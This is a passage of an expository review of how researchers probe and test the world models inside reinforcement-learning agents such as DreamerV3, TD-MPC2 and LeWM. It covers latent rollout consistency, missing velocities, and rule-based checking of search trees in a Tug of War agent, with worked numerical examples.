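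The other four measures did better but were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin compared very similar autoencoders, the rankings from different measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Chanin did not test game agents or the board-game benchmark. That benchmark does have true labels, but they cover only properties that a person listed in advance, so a feature that represented a plan or a mistaken belief about the position could not raise the score.

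### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a NeurIPS interpretability workshop paper, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the network that store and use memories. The study searches for a circuit, a small set of parameters that can do the task alone, and does not rely on sparse autoencoders. Such methods usually give each parameter a mask value between 0 and 1, train the masks to preserve performance while penalising every parameter kept, and then round each mask to 0 (remove) or 1 (keep).

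Sobotka found circuits that retained full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the parameters. The circuits appeared early in training. Sobotka also edited them after training to change the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%. This is evidence that the agent uses the circuits.

The small size of a circuit is harder to interpret, because choosing which parameters to keep is a form of training and can create an ability as well as reveal one. Sobotka reports that applying the masks to undertrained models improved them, which suggests that the masks add some ability. A circuit that is sufficient for a task may therefore differ from the mechanism the full network uses.

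### Information that is present and information the agent uses

When a probe fails to find information in the latent state, training the model to keep that information can test whether its absence limited the agent. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) adds a loss for predicting object locations from Dreamer's latent state, in mazes where the agent has to remember where objects are. The agent played significantly better, and the study concludes that memory was the bottleneck. Lu and colleagues added a reconstruction loss for the Pong ball alone, averaged over the ball's pixels so that its small size did not reduce its weight. Policies trained inside the frozen models then scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five designs, though all remained far from the maximum of 21. Because both experiments change the training, they show that keeping the information helps, but not how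 the original agent used the little it had.

An agent can also fail to use information that its model retains. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences for certain moves override its internal look-ahead. If so, finding the look-ahead inside the network would not be enough to predict the move. Wang, He and colleagues report the opposite fault in *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*. They compared games that show the agent everything with versions that hide part of the state, and found value functions that spread credit over irrelevant parts of the agent's history.

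A world model can retain enough information for a task that the agent can no longer perform. The clearest example comes from agents of the DreamerV3 family that learned several small grid-world tasks in sequence. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* reports that the world model kept the old tasks' rewards, values and dynamics while the policy lost the ability to perform them. With the world model frozen and the same imagined data used for both methods, reinforcement learning restored a lost skill in none of three runs, while training the policy to imitate the best imagined rollouts restored it in all three. The imitation training required no new play in the real environment.

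## Testing whether predicted latent states follow the real game

Even if a probe can find the ball in every real frame, the model's predicted states may no longer show where it is after a few steps. To test the predictions, a researcher can record a game, give the model the opening observations and the recorded actions, and let it predict a sequence of latent states. Each prediction should match the latent state that the encoder computes from the real screen at the same step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turned this comparison into a score and applied it to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Some of the agents that earned the most reward made some of the least accurate predictions.

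The score measures how far a model departs from the first condition for faithfulness, that predicting from an encoded state gives the same result as taking the real step and encoding the outcome. Probes test the second condition, that no two states share a latent state.

### Latent rollout consistency

Let z be the latent state that the encoder computes from the real game at step H, and ẑ the latent state that the model predicts for that step from the start of the episode. Latent rollout consistency is

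LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²,

where both sums run over the test episodes and z̄ is the average of z at step H. This is the R² of a probe, applied to whole latent states, so a faithful model scores 1 at every horizon and one that always predicts the average latent state scores 0.

Suppose the latent state in Catch has two numbers, the ball's column and its direction (−1 for left, 1 for right). In each of four rounds, we compare the predicted numbers with those from the real game after three steps.

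| Round | Column, encoded | Column, predicted | Direction, encoded | Direction, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | −1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 2 for the column and 16 for the direction. The squared deviations of the encoded values from their averages add up to 136 for the column and 4 for the direction, so LRC(3) = 1 − 18/140 = 0.87. The score is this high even though the model predicts the wrong direction in every round, because the column varies far more than the direction. LRC can therefore be high even when the model mispredicts a quantity that varies little, including one that the agent's next move depends on.

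A partly collapsed encoder can score even better. If it records only the paddle's column, the dynamics model can compute the next latent state exactly from the current one and the action. LRC is then 1 at every horizon, although the latent state contains no information about the ball. If the encoder gives every screen the same latent state, both sums are 0 and the score is undefined. But if the latent states vary even slightly, the score is high when the model predicts that variation well.

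Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, observed something similar in small models of soft objects pushed by a force. One of the study's error measures divides the prediction error by the variance of the encoded states, so it equals 1 − LRC. Models trained on prediction error alone did much better on this measure than models with an added term against collapse, but most of the variation in their latent states lay in a few directions. The added term did not reliably prevent this concentration. In one model that used it, the 128 numbers of the latent state varied as if there were only about two.

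### Adding known faults to a perfect model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider first tested their measures on a CartPole planner that used the real simulator as its model, so they could add errors of known size. As the previous section described, noise in the transitions lowered the reward while the probes stayed perfect. LRC fell along with the reward, and it did so again when the planner worked with a scrambled but invertible version of the state.

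Another experiment kept the transitions exact and added the noise to the encoder instead. LRC at 30 steps collapsed, but nonlinear probes still recovered the state well and the reward could stay high. A small initial error can grow a lot over a rollout. If it grows by 10% per step, it is about 17 times as large after 30 steps. The planner executes only the first action of each plan before it encodes the state again, which probably limits the harm. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics model is bad or that the agent plays badly.

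### Three agents on three simple tasks

The main experiment used three control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does the same by moving a cart to which the pole is attached. This version is harder than the one in earlier sections, where the pole starts upright. In Reacher, a two-part arm moves its fingertip to a target. Three to six numbers fully describe the state of each game. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple tasks because a model that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

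For each task, every agent was trained on images and, separately, on the true state, with four random seeds for each input type, for a total of 72 models. DreamerV3 learns with a decoder, TD-MPC2 learns by predicting latent states, rewards and values, and LeWM learns by predicting latent states without using rewards. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 played with their own learned controllers. LeWM has no controller, so a planner searched for action sequences in its model, using a decoder trained on true states to measure the distance to the goal.

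The test data for each task were 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, played by a random policy that reached a wide range of positions and speeds. LRC was calculated from one rollout per episode, except for DreamerV3, where 500 rollouts were averaged because its model is stochastic. The comparisons were an ordinary network trained to predict the true state directly and a "persistence" baseline that assumes nothing ever changes.

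Predictions from models trained on images diverged from the real game sooner than those from models trained on the true state, and the image-trained models' LRC approached that of the persistence baseline. In decoded CartPole rollouts, all three agents' predictions from images stopped matching the pole's real movement within 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider equate 30 steps with 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one place and 0.3 seconds in another.

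High reward did not require a high LRC. The clearest contrast was between two CartPole agents that received one image at a time plus the true velocities. TD-MPC2 got a reward of 865 with an LRC of 5% at 30 steps, while LeWM got 195 with an LRC of 94.4%. LeWM depends on its rollouts to find the whole swing-up, which takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate short rollouts were not enough. TD-MPC2 can rely on its learned policy and values.

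According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This is too strong for the models trained on the true state, though it fits those trained on images much better. On CartPole, the state version of LeWM, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built themselves, had an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and scored 757, not far below TD-MPC2's 878 from the same input.

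### How an agent can play well with a poor model

Lu and colleagues found the same mismatch without comparing latent states. Besides their tests in Pong, they trained new policies inside frozen world models for 26 Atari games. The new policies scored lower than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for STORM. They suggest that a world model may help a policy improve without being a reliable simulator, mainly by producing extra training data close to what the agent is already doing, while new experience keeps correcting the model.

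To test whether continual correction explains the mismatch, researchers froze the world models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. The agents based on DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected. A third agent showed a weaker effect, a fourth did not get worse, and STORM's results showed no consistent pattern. Continual correction therefore seems to explain part of the mismatch, and more of it for some agents than for others.

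These agents may also not need an accurate 30-step rollout. DreamerV3 trains its policy on 16-step rollouts. When it acts, it uses the model's encoder and memory to compute the current latent state, but it does not predict ahead. A low score at step 30 therefore reflects predictions further ahead than any used to train its policy, so LRC at shorter horizons is more relevant to how DreamerV3 plays.

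### Missing velocities

Probes recovered positions with errors of 0% to 7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3% to 22%. On this scale, 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Models trained on images were much worse at velocities than models trained on the true state. Prediction errors were largest where the cart or pole moved fast.

To find out how much the missing velocities mattered, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the CartPole image models with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. During the test rollouts, the models received the velocities only at the start and had to predict them from then on. The table gives LRC at 10 steps and the velocity error, both as percentages.

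| Input | DreamerV3: LRC | TD-MPC2: LRC | LeWM: LRC | DreamerV3: velocity error | TD-MPC2: velocity error | LeWM: velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 | 29.6 | 96.7 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Images and velocities | 37.9 | 80.8 | 99.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Single image | – | 27.7 | 79.4 | – | 130.6 | 130.4 |
| Single image and velocities | – | 79.5 | 99.3 | – | 1.8 | 1.3 |

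In the rows marked "Images", TD-MPC2 and LeWM receive three frames at a time, while DreamerV3 receives one frame and relies on its memory. Adding velocities helped TD-MPC2 most, but it still did worse than the true-state version. DreamerV3's LRC fell. Its velocity error hardly changed, so its latent state apparently never included the added velocities in a usable form, and we can conclude little from its result about whether velocities matter. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect a mismatch between DreamerV3's encoder, which received the velocities, and its dynamics predictor, which did not.

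Part of LeWM's problem comes from its design. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that its encoder computes each latent state from a single frame, and that the model is trained to predict another such latent state. Two game states with the same positions but opposite velocities look identical in a single frame, so any such encoder gives them the same latent state. This breaks the second condition for faithfulness. Under the usual squared-error loss, the best prediction from that latent state is an average over the possible velocities, like the ball in Catch that falls straight down.

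Maes and colleagues had used probes for physical quantities as a first measure of LeWM's physical understanding. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues probed the released LeWM models on four tasks, linear probes found positions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98 but did no better than chance on velocities, even with three consecutive latent states as input. (An earlier version of their test split the data by frame instead of by episode and gave a false R² of about 0.86.)

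Three accurate positions don't necessarily reveal a velocity, because subtracting them magnifies their errors. Suppose a probe in Catch predicts the ball's column with an R² of 0.95. The variance of its error is 5% of 33.25, or about 1.7. If the errors in two frames are independent, their difference has a variance of 3.3, while the ball's movement of one column left or right has a variance of only 1. The best linear estimate of the direction then has an R² of 0.23. The velocity of a slower object would be even harder to estimate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider got a velocity error of only 10% with a nonlinear probe on three LeWM latent states, but the pole in their task moves fast.

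Zhang, Liu and colleagues also started pairs of rollouts from the same image with opposite velocities. In PushT, the real pairs drifted more than 230 pixels apart in six seconds, while the released LeWM model's predictions separated by less than 1% of the real distance. They had to change the simulator for this test, because objects in the official PushT task stop as soon as nothing pushes them. LeWM had not been trained on coasting objects, so its failure to predict coasting is unsurprising. The lack of coasting in the official task also explains how LeWM can do well there without velocities.

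Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a model that stores position and motion separately. In versions of Pendulum and CartPole where the agent had to stop at a goal, it finished 55% and 64% closer to the goal, respectively, than a baseline that received one frame. Because their model computes motion from three frames, this result shows that motion matters in these tasks, but not that a separate motion code is better than a history of frames. In an early version of the experiment, the model had no advantage over a baseline that received three frames.

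*LeHami* (2026) gives more evidence that a history of frames can make up for a missing velocity. It compares LeWM with a model whose latent state contains velocity by design. The second model predicted velocity better at first but lost this advantage after about ten steps, when LeWM had seen enough frames to infer the motion. By step 70, both had angle errors of more than 0.9 radians, or over 50 degrees. LeWM's predicted states were still spread out like real ones, so they would have looked plausible as a group, and only a comparison with the matching real states, as in LRC, exposes this kind of error.

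### Complete information in a difficult form

Even the positions that images do contain take a complicated calculation to recover. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated this difficulty by replacing the CartPole images with a scrambled version of the true state. Each layer of scrambling mixes the state's five numbers linearly, and between layers every negative number shrinks to a fifth of its size. Both operations are reversible, so the scrambling loses no information.

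LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling and failed with two or three. Its LRC also declined. A probe recovered positions with an error of about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two. The image version of LeWM also failed, with an error just above 1%. These differences are small for a probe, but they coincide with whether LeWM succeeded or failed. Probe error may therefore be more a symptom of the failures than their cause, since a planner also needs predictions that remain accurate throughout the swing-up.

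An encoder may fail on an image even when the screen contains everything it needs. Giving the agent more frames or a sharper picture would not fix such a failure.

### Whether predictions respond to actions

LRC uses only the actions that were actually taken. In a game where most events don't depend on the agent, a model could ignore the actions and still score well, but it would be useless for choosing between actions. Subramanian tested this by copying the simulator's full state and continuing from the same moment with two different forces. In 41.5% of the pairs, the objects moved differently but the resulting images were identical, so no model could have learned the difference from the images.

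Among the 579 pairs with the most visible differences, the encoded outcomes differed as expected, but the two predictions barely did. The typical squared distance between the predictions was 0.5% of that between the encoded outcomes for one model and 2.2% for the other. Randomly changing the starting latent state by as much as the outcomes differed moved the predictions far more than changing the action did. The networks therefore responded to changes in the latent state but made little use of the action. Both models were small, and the forces often moved the objects by less than a pixel, so larger agents with stronger actions may do better.

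In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether a probe can identify the action from the latent states before and after it. They train one probe on real steps and another on predicted steps, then test each on both. Suppose a model of Catch records each "left" action in an otherwise unused number of its predicted state. A probe trained on predictions will identify the action easily, but it will fail on encoded real screens, where that number doesn't record the action.

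In three planning tasks, how easily actions could be read from real steps matched planning success much better than prediction error did. This measure depends only on the encoder, so planning success may depend as much on how the encoder arranges the states as on how well the dynamics model predicts them. Measures from real and predicted steps also ranked pairs of models correctly 98.8% of the time when their success rates differed by more than 5%. Most of the models were variants of LeWM, so these measures might rank other agents less well.

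Researchers can also change the starting state instead of the action. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits the latent state of a model of two colliding objects, then lets the model run on its own and checks whether the rollout follows the intended new path. Edits confined to four directions in a latent state of 192 numbers could produce rollouts that did. However, the model's training included edited trajectories, and the paper does not claim that the state has only four dimensions.

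These tests mostly use continuous movement, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider leave open whether their results extend to discrete games. *Tape* (2026) offers a little evidence from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to set rules. The rollout error of a DreamerV3-style model grew about fourfold within 16 steps. When the rules changed, the model succeeded in about 3.6% of trials, compared with 18.7% for a planner that knew the true dynamics. The planner's success rate was also low, so an inaccurate model was only part of the difficulty.

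### Whether a model must keep the whole state

The second condition for faithfulness rules out every abstraction that merges states, even when the merged states are bisimilar. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider acknowledge that related theories allow such merging, but they want a model that can be used for any task in the same game.

Kim argues that a latent state should keep what its purpose requires and discard what interferes, so preserving more does not always improve it. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes such interference in a task with a robot arm and a cube. Changing only the appearance of the scene changed which actions LeWM's planner preferred, and the attempt failed even though the robot, cube and goal were in the same positions. A latent state that left out these visual details would have given the planner the same input both times.

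This objection is weaker for the three tasks that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose, because even bisimulation has to keep the velocities, as the leaning pole in CartPole showed. But the agent may not need precise velocities. Many different states can call for the same move, as the groups for Catch showed, and a controller that receives a new image at every step can correct small mistakes.

The random test policy is a more serious concern because it drives the cart and pole into fast movements that a trained agent may never make, and errors were largest at high speeds. He et al. found a similar weakness in MuZero, whose predictions were worst for action sequences it was unlikely to choose. The comparison between agents is also uneven because half of LeWM's training episodes came from the random policy, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own play.

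Unfamiliar actions cannot explain the whole gap between the versions trained on images and those trained on the true state, because both were tested the same way. At 10 steps, TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 97.4% with the true state and 29.6% with images, and adding the velocities raised the image result to 80.8%. The image encoder may still perform worse on unfamiliar scenes than a network that receives five numbers. Computing LRC on episodes from a trained agent would show how much of the gap remains in ordinary play.

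The argument for keeping more information in the latent state is much stronger if the task changes. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) considers tasks in which the game stays the same but the reward changes, for example because the goal moves to another square. An ordinary agent then has to train a new reward predictor, and its latent state may lack what the new reward depends on, such as the star in Catch. Even Kim's framework supports a fuller state in this case, since it includes the standard result that an agent can plan for any reward if it knows the rules and the probability of every possible state.

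Tamassia and colleagues keep DreamerV3's latent state and decoder, but make the model predict a few named quantities, such as the agent's coordinates, and compute the reward only from those. A person can then change the task by replacing the reward formula, without retraining the reward predictor. For example, if the model gives a 70% probability that the agent is in the new goal's column and 80% that it is in the goal's row, multiplying them gives a 56% predicted chance that it is at the goal. The agent can plan for the new goal or practise inside the model. This works only for tasks defined by the chosen quantities, and only if the model predicts them correctly, which usually requires their true values during training.

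### Knowledge in the value network

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that an agent with a poor model may have stored the missing knowledge in its policy and value networks. They did not test this, but they cite *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which recovers a model of a game from an agent's action values. Its method, P-learning, keeps the action values fixed and adjusts the model until the two satisfy the Bellman equation, whereas Q-learning adjusts the values to fit a given game.

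Suppose that in a small maze, "up" leads to square L, and that L and another square, R, are both two steps from the exit. With a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and γ = 0.9, "up" has a value of 0.81 whether it leads to L or R. Suppose the agent has also learned to reach a second goal for the same reward, and that this goal is one step from L and three from R. For this goal, the value of "up" is 0.9 but would be 0.73 if it led to R, so the two values together identify the next square as L.

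Letcher and colleagues prove that in a game with finitely many states and no randomness, exact values for one reward function are almost always enough. The maze exit is an exception because many squares share the same value. Games with randomness generally require values for about as many reward functions as there are states, unless each action has only a few possible outcomes.

Their experiments needed fewer goals than the theory requires. They trained a model-free Reacher agent to reach four positions. Its action values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a target speed, although the agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, the models recovered from agents that performed better were also more accurate.

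This makes the suggestion plausible, but it doesn't apply directly to the agents that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned one task each, and the theory provides no guarantee for a single task with continuous movement. P-learning also needs action values, whereas DreamerV3 learns state values. Most importantly, the Reacher agent received the true angles and velocities as input, and Letcher and colleagues do not cover games where part of the state is hidden.

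In DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the policy and value networks read the latent state. These networks can make up for a poor dynamics model by storing general knowledge, such as how a moving pole will swing, but they still need the encoder to preserve facts about the present, such as which way the pole is moving. The velocity errors of around 10% suggest that the image encoders kept most of this information, so the value network could use it. If TD-MPC2 succeeds because these networks compensate for a poor dynamics model, its decoded rollouts are among the least accurate records of what it has learned.

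## Checking search trees built from readable states

When an agent plans over named quantities, a person can read its predictions without a decoder or a probe and compare them with the rules of the game. Researchers at Oregon State University built such an agent for a strategy game called Tug of War. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin et al., 2021) describes how five of the agent's developers searched its plans for errors by eye. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai et al., 2022) turns such errors into rules that a computer can check. Both teams found impossible predictions in an agent that usually wins, but neither tested whether correcting the predictions would make it win more often.

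### The game and its abstract state

Tug of War runs on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. A new wave starts every 30 seconds, and before each wave, each player picks one lane and buys buildings there. Every building produces one unit per wave, and the units walk towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. Players can also buy up to three pylons, which raise their income. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses. The only reward is 1 for a win.

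The designers reduced this game to a short list of quantities.

| | In the abstract state | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Health of all four | – |
| Units | Number of each type in each quarter of each lane, for both players | Exact positions, and the health of each unit |
| Buildings | Number of each type in each lane, and of pylons, for both players | – |
| Money | What the agent has not spent | What the opponent has not spent |
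| Time | Number of the wave | What happened in earlier waves |

As described, the abstract state has 68 numbers, 48 of which are unit counts. A healthy marine about to leave a quarter of the lane counts the same as a nearly dead one that has just entered it. Lam and colleagues consider the list detailed enough for a person to understand the state of the game and choose a sensible action.

### A two-step search

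The agent learned three components from play. A dynamics model predicts the abstract state 30 seconds later from the current one and both players' purchases. An action ranker orders the possible purchases by how good they seem. A value function estimates the probability of winning.

The ranker and the value function both come from one network, which learned action values during two days of play against a growing pool of earlier agents. It outputs a separate probability for each way the game can end, such as the agent destroying the enemy's top base. The value is the sum of the probabilities of the endings in which the agent wins. The dynamics model is a second network that always gives the same prediction for the same input, although damage in the real game is partly random.

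A player can sometimes choose among thousands of purchases, so the search examines only those that the ranker puts first. At the root it keeps 20 of the agent's actions and 10 of the opponent's, which makes 200 combinations and 200 predicted states. From each of these it keeps 5 and 3, which adds 3,000 states one minute ahead. The value function scores the 3,000 final states, and minimax works back to a score for each root action:

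score(a) = min over e of [ max over a′ of ( min over e′ of V(s″) ) ]

Here a and e are the two players' purchases in this wave, a′ and e′ are those in the next, and V(s″) is the estimated probability of winning from the final state.

Suppose one purchase leads to a value of 0.55 after the opponent's best reply, 0.65 after the next best and up to 0.9 after the others. A second purchase leads to values between 0.6 and 0.7. Minimax scores each purchase by its lowest value, so the scores are 0.55 and 0.6, and the agent makes the second purchase. Now suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that one of the agent's bases recovers after the best reply to the first purchase, which raises that value from 0.55 to 0.75. The lowest value for the first purchase is now 0.65, so the agent chooses it instead. A single error has less influence in MuZero's search, which averages many values. However, minimax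 ignores most of the 3,000 values, and an error in one of those has no effect.

### Errors found by reading the tree

The developers viewed recorded games in a replay window. At any decision, they could see a chart of the estimated winning chances for the 20 root actions and open the search tree behind it. The tree first showed only the best line of play for both sides according to minimax. They could then open the next-best action, follow it to the end, and place branches side by side to compare them. Each predicted state appeared as a small map with unit counts and bars for base health.

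Three of the five people had written the main software, and the other two had designed the agent and its learning method. They spent about four hours on the task, over several sessions, and chose from 13 games the agent had lost. Early decisions were of little use because nearly all actions had the same chance of winning. The group therefore looked at decisions just before the estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and at decisions where it varied sharply between actions.

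They found several kinds of error:

- One of the agent's bases was almost destroyed in one predicted state and had more health in the next. Bases cannot regain health in this game.
- The opponent had two immortals in a lane where it had no building to produce them.
- In two branches, both players bought only in the top lane, yet the predicted number of marines in the bottom lane differed between the branches.
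- A predicted state left the agent with a base at about zero health, which should have ended the game. The search predicted another wave anyway and gave the agent some chance of winning it.
- Two nearly identical lines of play ended in nearly identical states, but the value function predicted a win in the top lane for one and in the bottom lane for the other.

The search procedure, as well as the networks, may be at fault for the continued game. Lam and colleagues note that the search could have treated a base with almost no health as destroyed and stopped there. MuZero also searches past the end of a game, but its training covers such positions. The last error on the list may be harmless, because the agent scores a state by adding up its chances in both lanes, and moving probability between lanes need not change the total.

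Most of these errors are easy to describe in general terms, so a program can look for more of them. The group wrote a script that searched every tree from six lost games for bases that gained health. In four of the games, the agent had predicted such a gain shortly before it lost, and some of the gains were larger than 10%. This does not show that the error caused the losses. The group suspected that the model was poorly trained on bases with very low health, because the agent's own bases seldom fell that low late in training. Games that end when one of the agent's bases is destroyed are likely to include such positions, so the error could appear in them whether or not it changed a decision. It would have been useful to compare these games with ones the agent won after nearly losing a base.

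### Rules as database queries

The 2022 method by Lam and colleagues takes its name and idea from CheckList, a way of testing language programs that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020. For example, someone testing a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative can write a template that negates positive sentences, generate thousands of examples, and count how often the program's answer fails to change. The 2022 method applies the same idea to the predictions inside a search tree.

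Their software stores the trees in a database. One table holds the states, with a column for each quantity, such as the number of the agent's marine buildings in the top lane. Another holds the actions, each linked to the state before it, and a third holds the predicted winning chances. A rule describes something that should rarely or never happen. The software turns the rule into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and every row the query returns is a violation.

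| Kind of rule | Example | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| State | immortal units > 0 and immortal buildings = 0 | The predicted state has units that nothing could have produced |
| Transition | inputState.friendlyHealthTop < outputState.friendlyHealthTop | The agent's top base gains health from one state to the next |
| Symmetry | chance of winning in the top lane differs by more than 0.1 from the chance in the bottom lane after the lanes are swapped | The prediction depends on which lane is called "top" |

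The transition rule is in the software's own notation. The other two are in shorthand, and the limit of 0.1 is only an illustration.

The software checks a state rule against one row of the table of states, and a transition rule against two rows joined by the action between them. Symmetry rules need predictions that the agent never made during the game, so the software creates a copy of each state and action with the lanes or the players swapped, runs the networks on the copy, and links the result to the original. For example, if the agent has a 70% chance of winning in the top lane, it should have a 70% chance of winning in the bottom lane of the mirrored position.

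The agent's developers picked one game that the agent had lost and tried the method on it. The game had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against various model-free agents.

| Impossible prediction | Violations | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Immortals without a building for them | 663 | 3 decisions, with 611 at the last one |
| Banelings without a building for them | 2 | Decision 2 |
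| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 | All decisions except the first two |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | 5 decisions |
| An enemy base is damaged although the agent has no buildings | 6,311 | The first 5 decisions |

(The paper also gives 1,227 as the largest number of transitions in one tree. Twenty-nine trees of that size would hold only 35,583, so one of the figures must be wrong. The paper's figure of 3,680 predicted states for a tree fits the total much better.)

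The developers have a plausible explanation for the difference between immortals and banelings. Banelings are cheaper and the agent buys them more often, so the model has seen more examples of how they appear. They also noticed that the health errors were most common when the agent's base was weak, as in the earlier study. For both problems, they suggest more training on the neglected situations.

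### Rules written by newcomers

Developers know where their agent is likely to fail, so Lam and colleagues also tested the method with seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could.

They wrote 126, of which the research team judged 98 sound, meaning that they follow from the rules of the game and any violation is an error. Another 12 described things that usually hold, so a violation is worth investigating. The remaining 16 rested on a misunderstanding of the game, and a violation would have led a developer to look for a problem that did not exist.

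Of the 110 usable rules, 61 concerned cause and effect, with violations such as units without buildings or a predicted win that the state of the bases ruled out. Another 22 concerned symmetry, 20 concerned values outside their possible range, and 7 concerned quantities that can only rise or only fall. One student wrote that an agent whose top base has zero health should have no chance of winning in the top lane, and the agent broke even this rule. About two thirds of the usable rules were not adapted from the examples the students had received.

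The number of rules a student writes is a poor guide to how much of the agent those rules test. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly upper and lower limits for a narrow set of quantities. Another wrote only 13, but they covered 10 of the 15 types of error that the researchers distinguished. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether students with these queries find more errors than students who only read the trees.

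### How much the violations matter

The 26,540 violations of the health rule are about 26% of all predicted transitions in that game. Lam and colleagues call them non-trivial, but the model may be less flawed than the count suggests, because the count does not include the size of each gain. In the paper's demonstration of the software, a base's health rises from 1,991 points to 1,994, a gain of 0.15% of the full 2,000.

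A rule with no tolerance would flag even an excellent model. Suppose a base takes no damage during a wave, and the network's predictions are off by about one point, too high as often as too low. Half of the predictions would then break the rule, although no decision could depend on a one-point error. Ignoring gains below, say, 100 points would separate these cases from the gains of more than 10% that the earlier script found.

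Many violations can also come from a single mistake, because all the predictions in one tree start from the same position. If the model overrates the health of a base there, the same error can appear in thousands of branches. The number of decisions affected is therefore more informative than the number of violations. The health of the enemy's top base was wrong almost throughout the game, while that of the agent's own top base was wrong at only five decisions. The rarer error may well be more dangerous, because a false gain in health for the agent's own base hides a threat, whereas one for an enemy base makes the position look worse than it is.

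The developers could have used their existing tools to check whether any of these errors changed a move. For each decision, they could lower every impossible health value to its previous level, rerun the search, and see whether the agent chose a different action. If it did, they could play out both actions in the real game. Neither study reports such a test, or a comparison of the agent's results before and after further training. An agent that wins at least 80% of its games must be making mostly good decisions despite the violations, at least against those opponents.

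A repair can also satisfy a rule without improving the model. If the network predicted damage instead of health and could not output a negative number, it would never predict that a base gains health. The query would then return nothing, even though the network's predictions might be as wrong as before.

### Losses that no rule can reveal

Poor play can come from the abstraction as well as from errors in learning. Two positions that differ only in what the abstraction leaves out have the same abstract state, so the agent must treat them alike however well it has learned. Lam, Lin and colleagues overlook this when they write that the agent would play perfectly if its learned components were perfect, and that any poor play must therefore come from errors in learning.

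Suppose an enemy base has 150 points of health left and five of the agent's marines are in the last quarter of the lane. If the marines are healthy and near the base, they do 200 points of damage during the next wave and win the game. If they are badly wounded, they die without doing any damage. When the two cases are equally common, a deterministic model trained on squared error predicts 100 points of damage and a base with 50 points left, which matches neither real outcome. The prediction still passes every check, because the predicted health has fallen and is between 0 and 2,000, and the marines could have caused the drop.

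Other rules of this kind would not help. Their only inputs are the abstract state, the actions and the prediction, and the prediction depends only on the first two. Any such rule therefore gives the same result for the healthy marines as for the wounded ones.

The reverse also holds for several of the rules. In the real game, no base gains health, no health value leaves its range, and no immortal appears without a building. An average of outcomes that obey these rules obeys them too. A model that had learned the averages perfectly would never break them, so a violation points to imperfect learning and not to the missing details. (This applies to predictions from real positions. In the second step of the search, the input is itself a prediction and might contain two and a half marines, for which the game has no outcome to average.)

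Violations of symmetry rules are harder to interpret. If the agent tends to fight harder in the top lane, the marines there may be more wounded on average than those in the bottom lane. The same unit counts would then lead to different average outcomes in the two lanes, and a perfectly trained model would reproduce that difference. A symmetry violation can therefore come from a model error or from a real difference between the lanes that unit counts don't capture.

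Measuring what the abstraction loses requires the real game. Let X be the damage to a base during the next wave, for a fixed abstract state and fixed purchases. Its variance has two parts:

Var(X) = (average variance of X within each full state) + (variance between the full states' averages).

The first part is the game's randomness, which no abstraction could remove. The second is the loss. In the example it is 100² = 10,000, because the averages of 200 and 0 each differ from the overall average of 100 by 100. A researcher could estimate both parts by running the simulator many times from each of several full states that share the same 68 numbers but differ in unit health and positions. The loss would matter only if the best purchase differed between the states.

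The agent's record does not show how much the abstraction weakens its play, because its opponents were trained in the same way and learned action values over the same abstract states. They could not see a unit's health either, so they could not exploit an opponent that ignored it.

### Axes tied to actions

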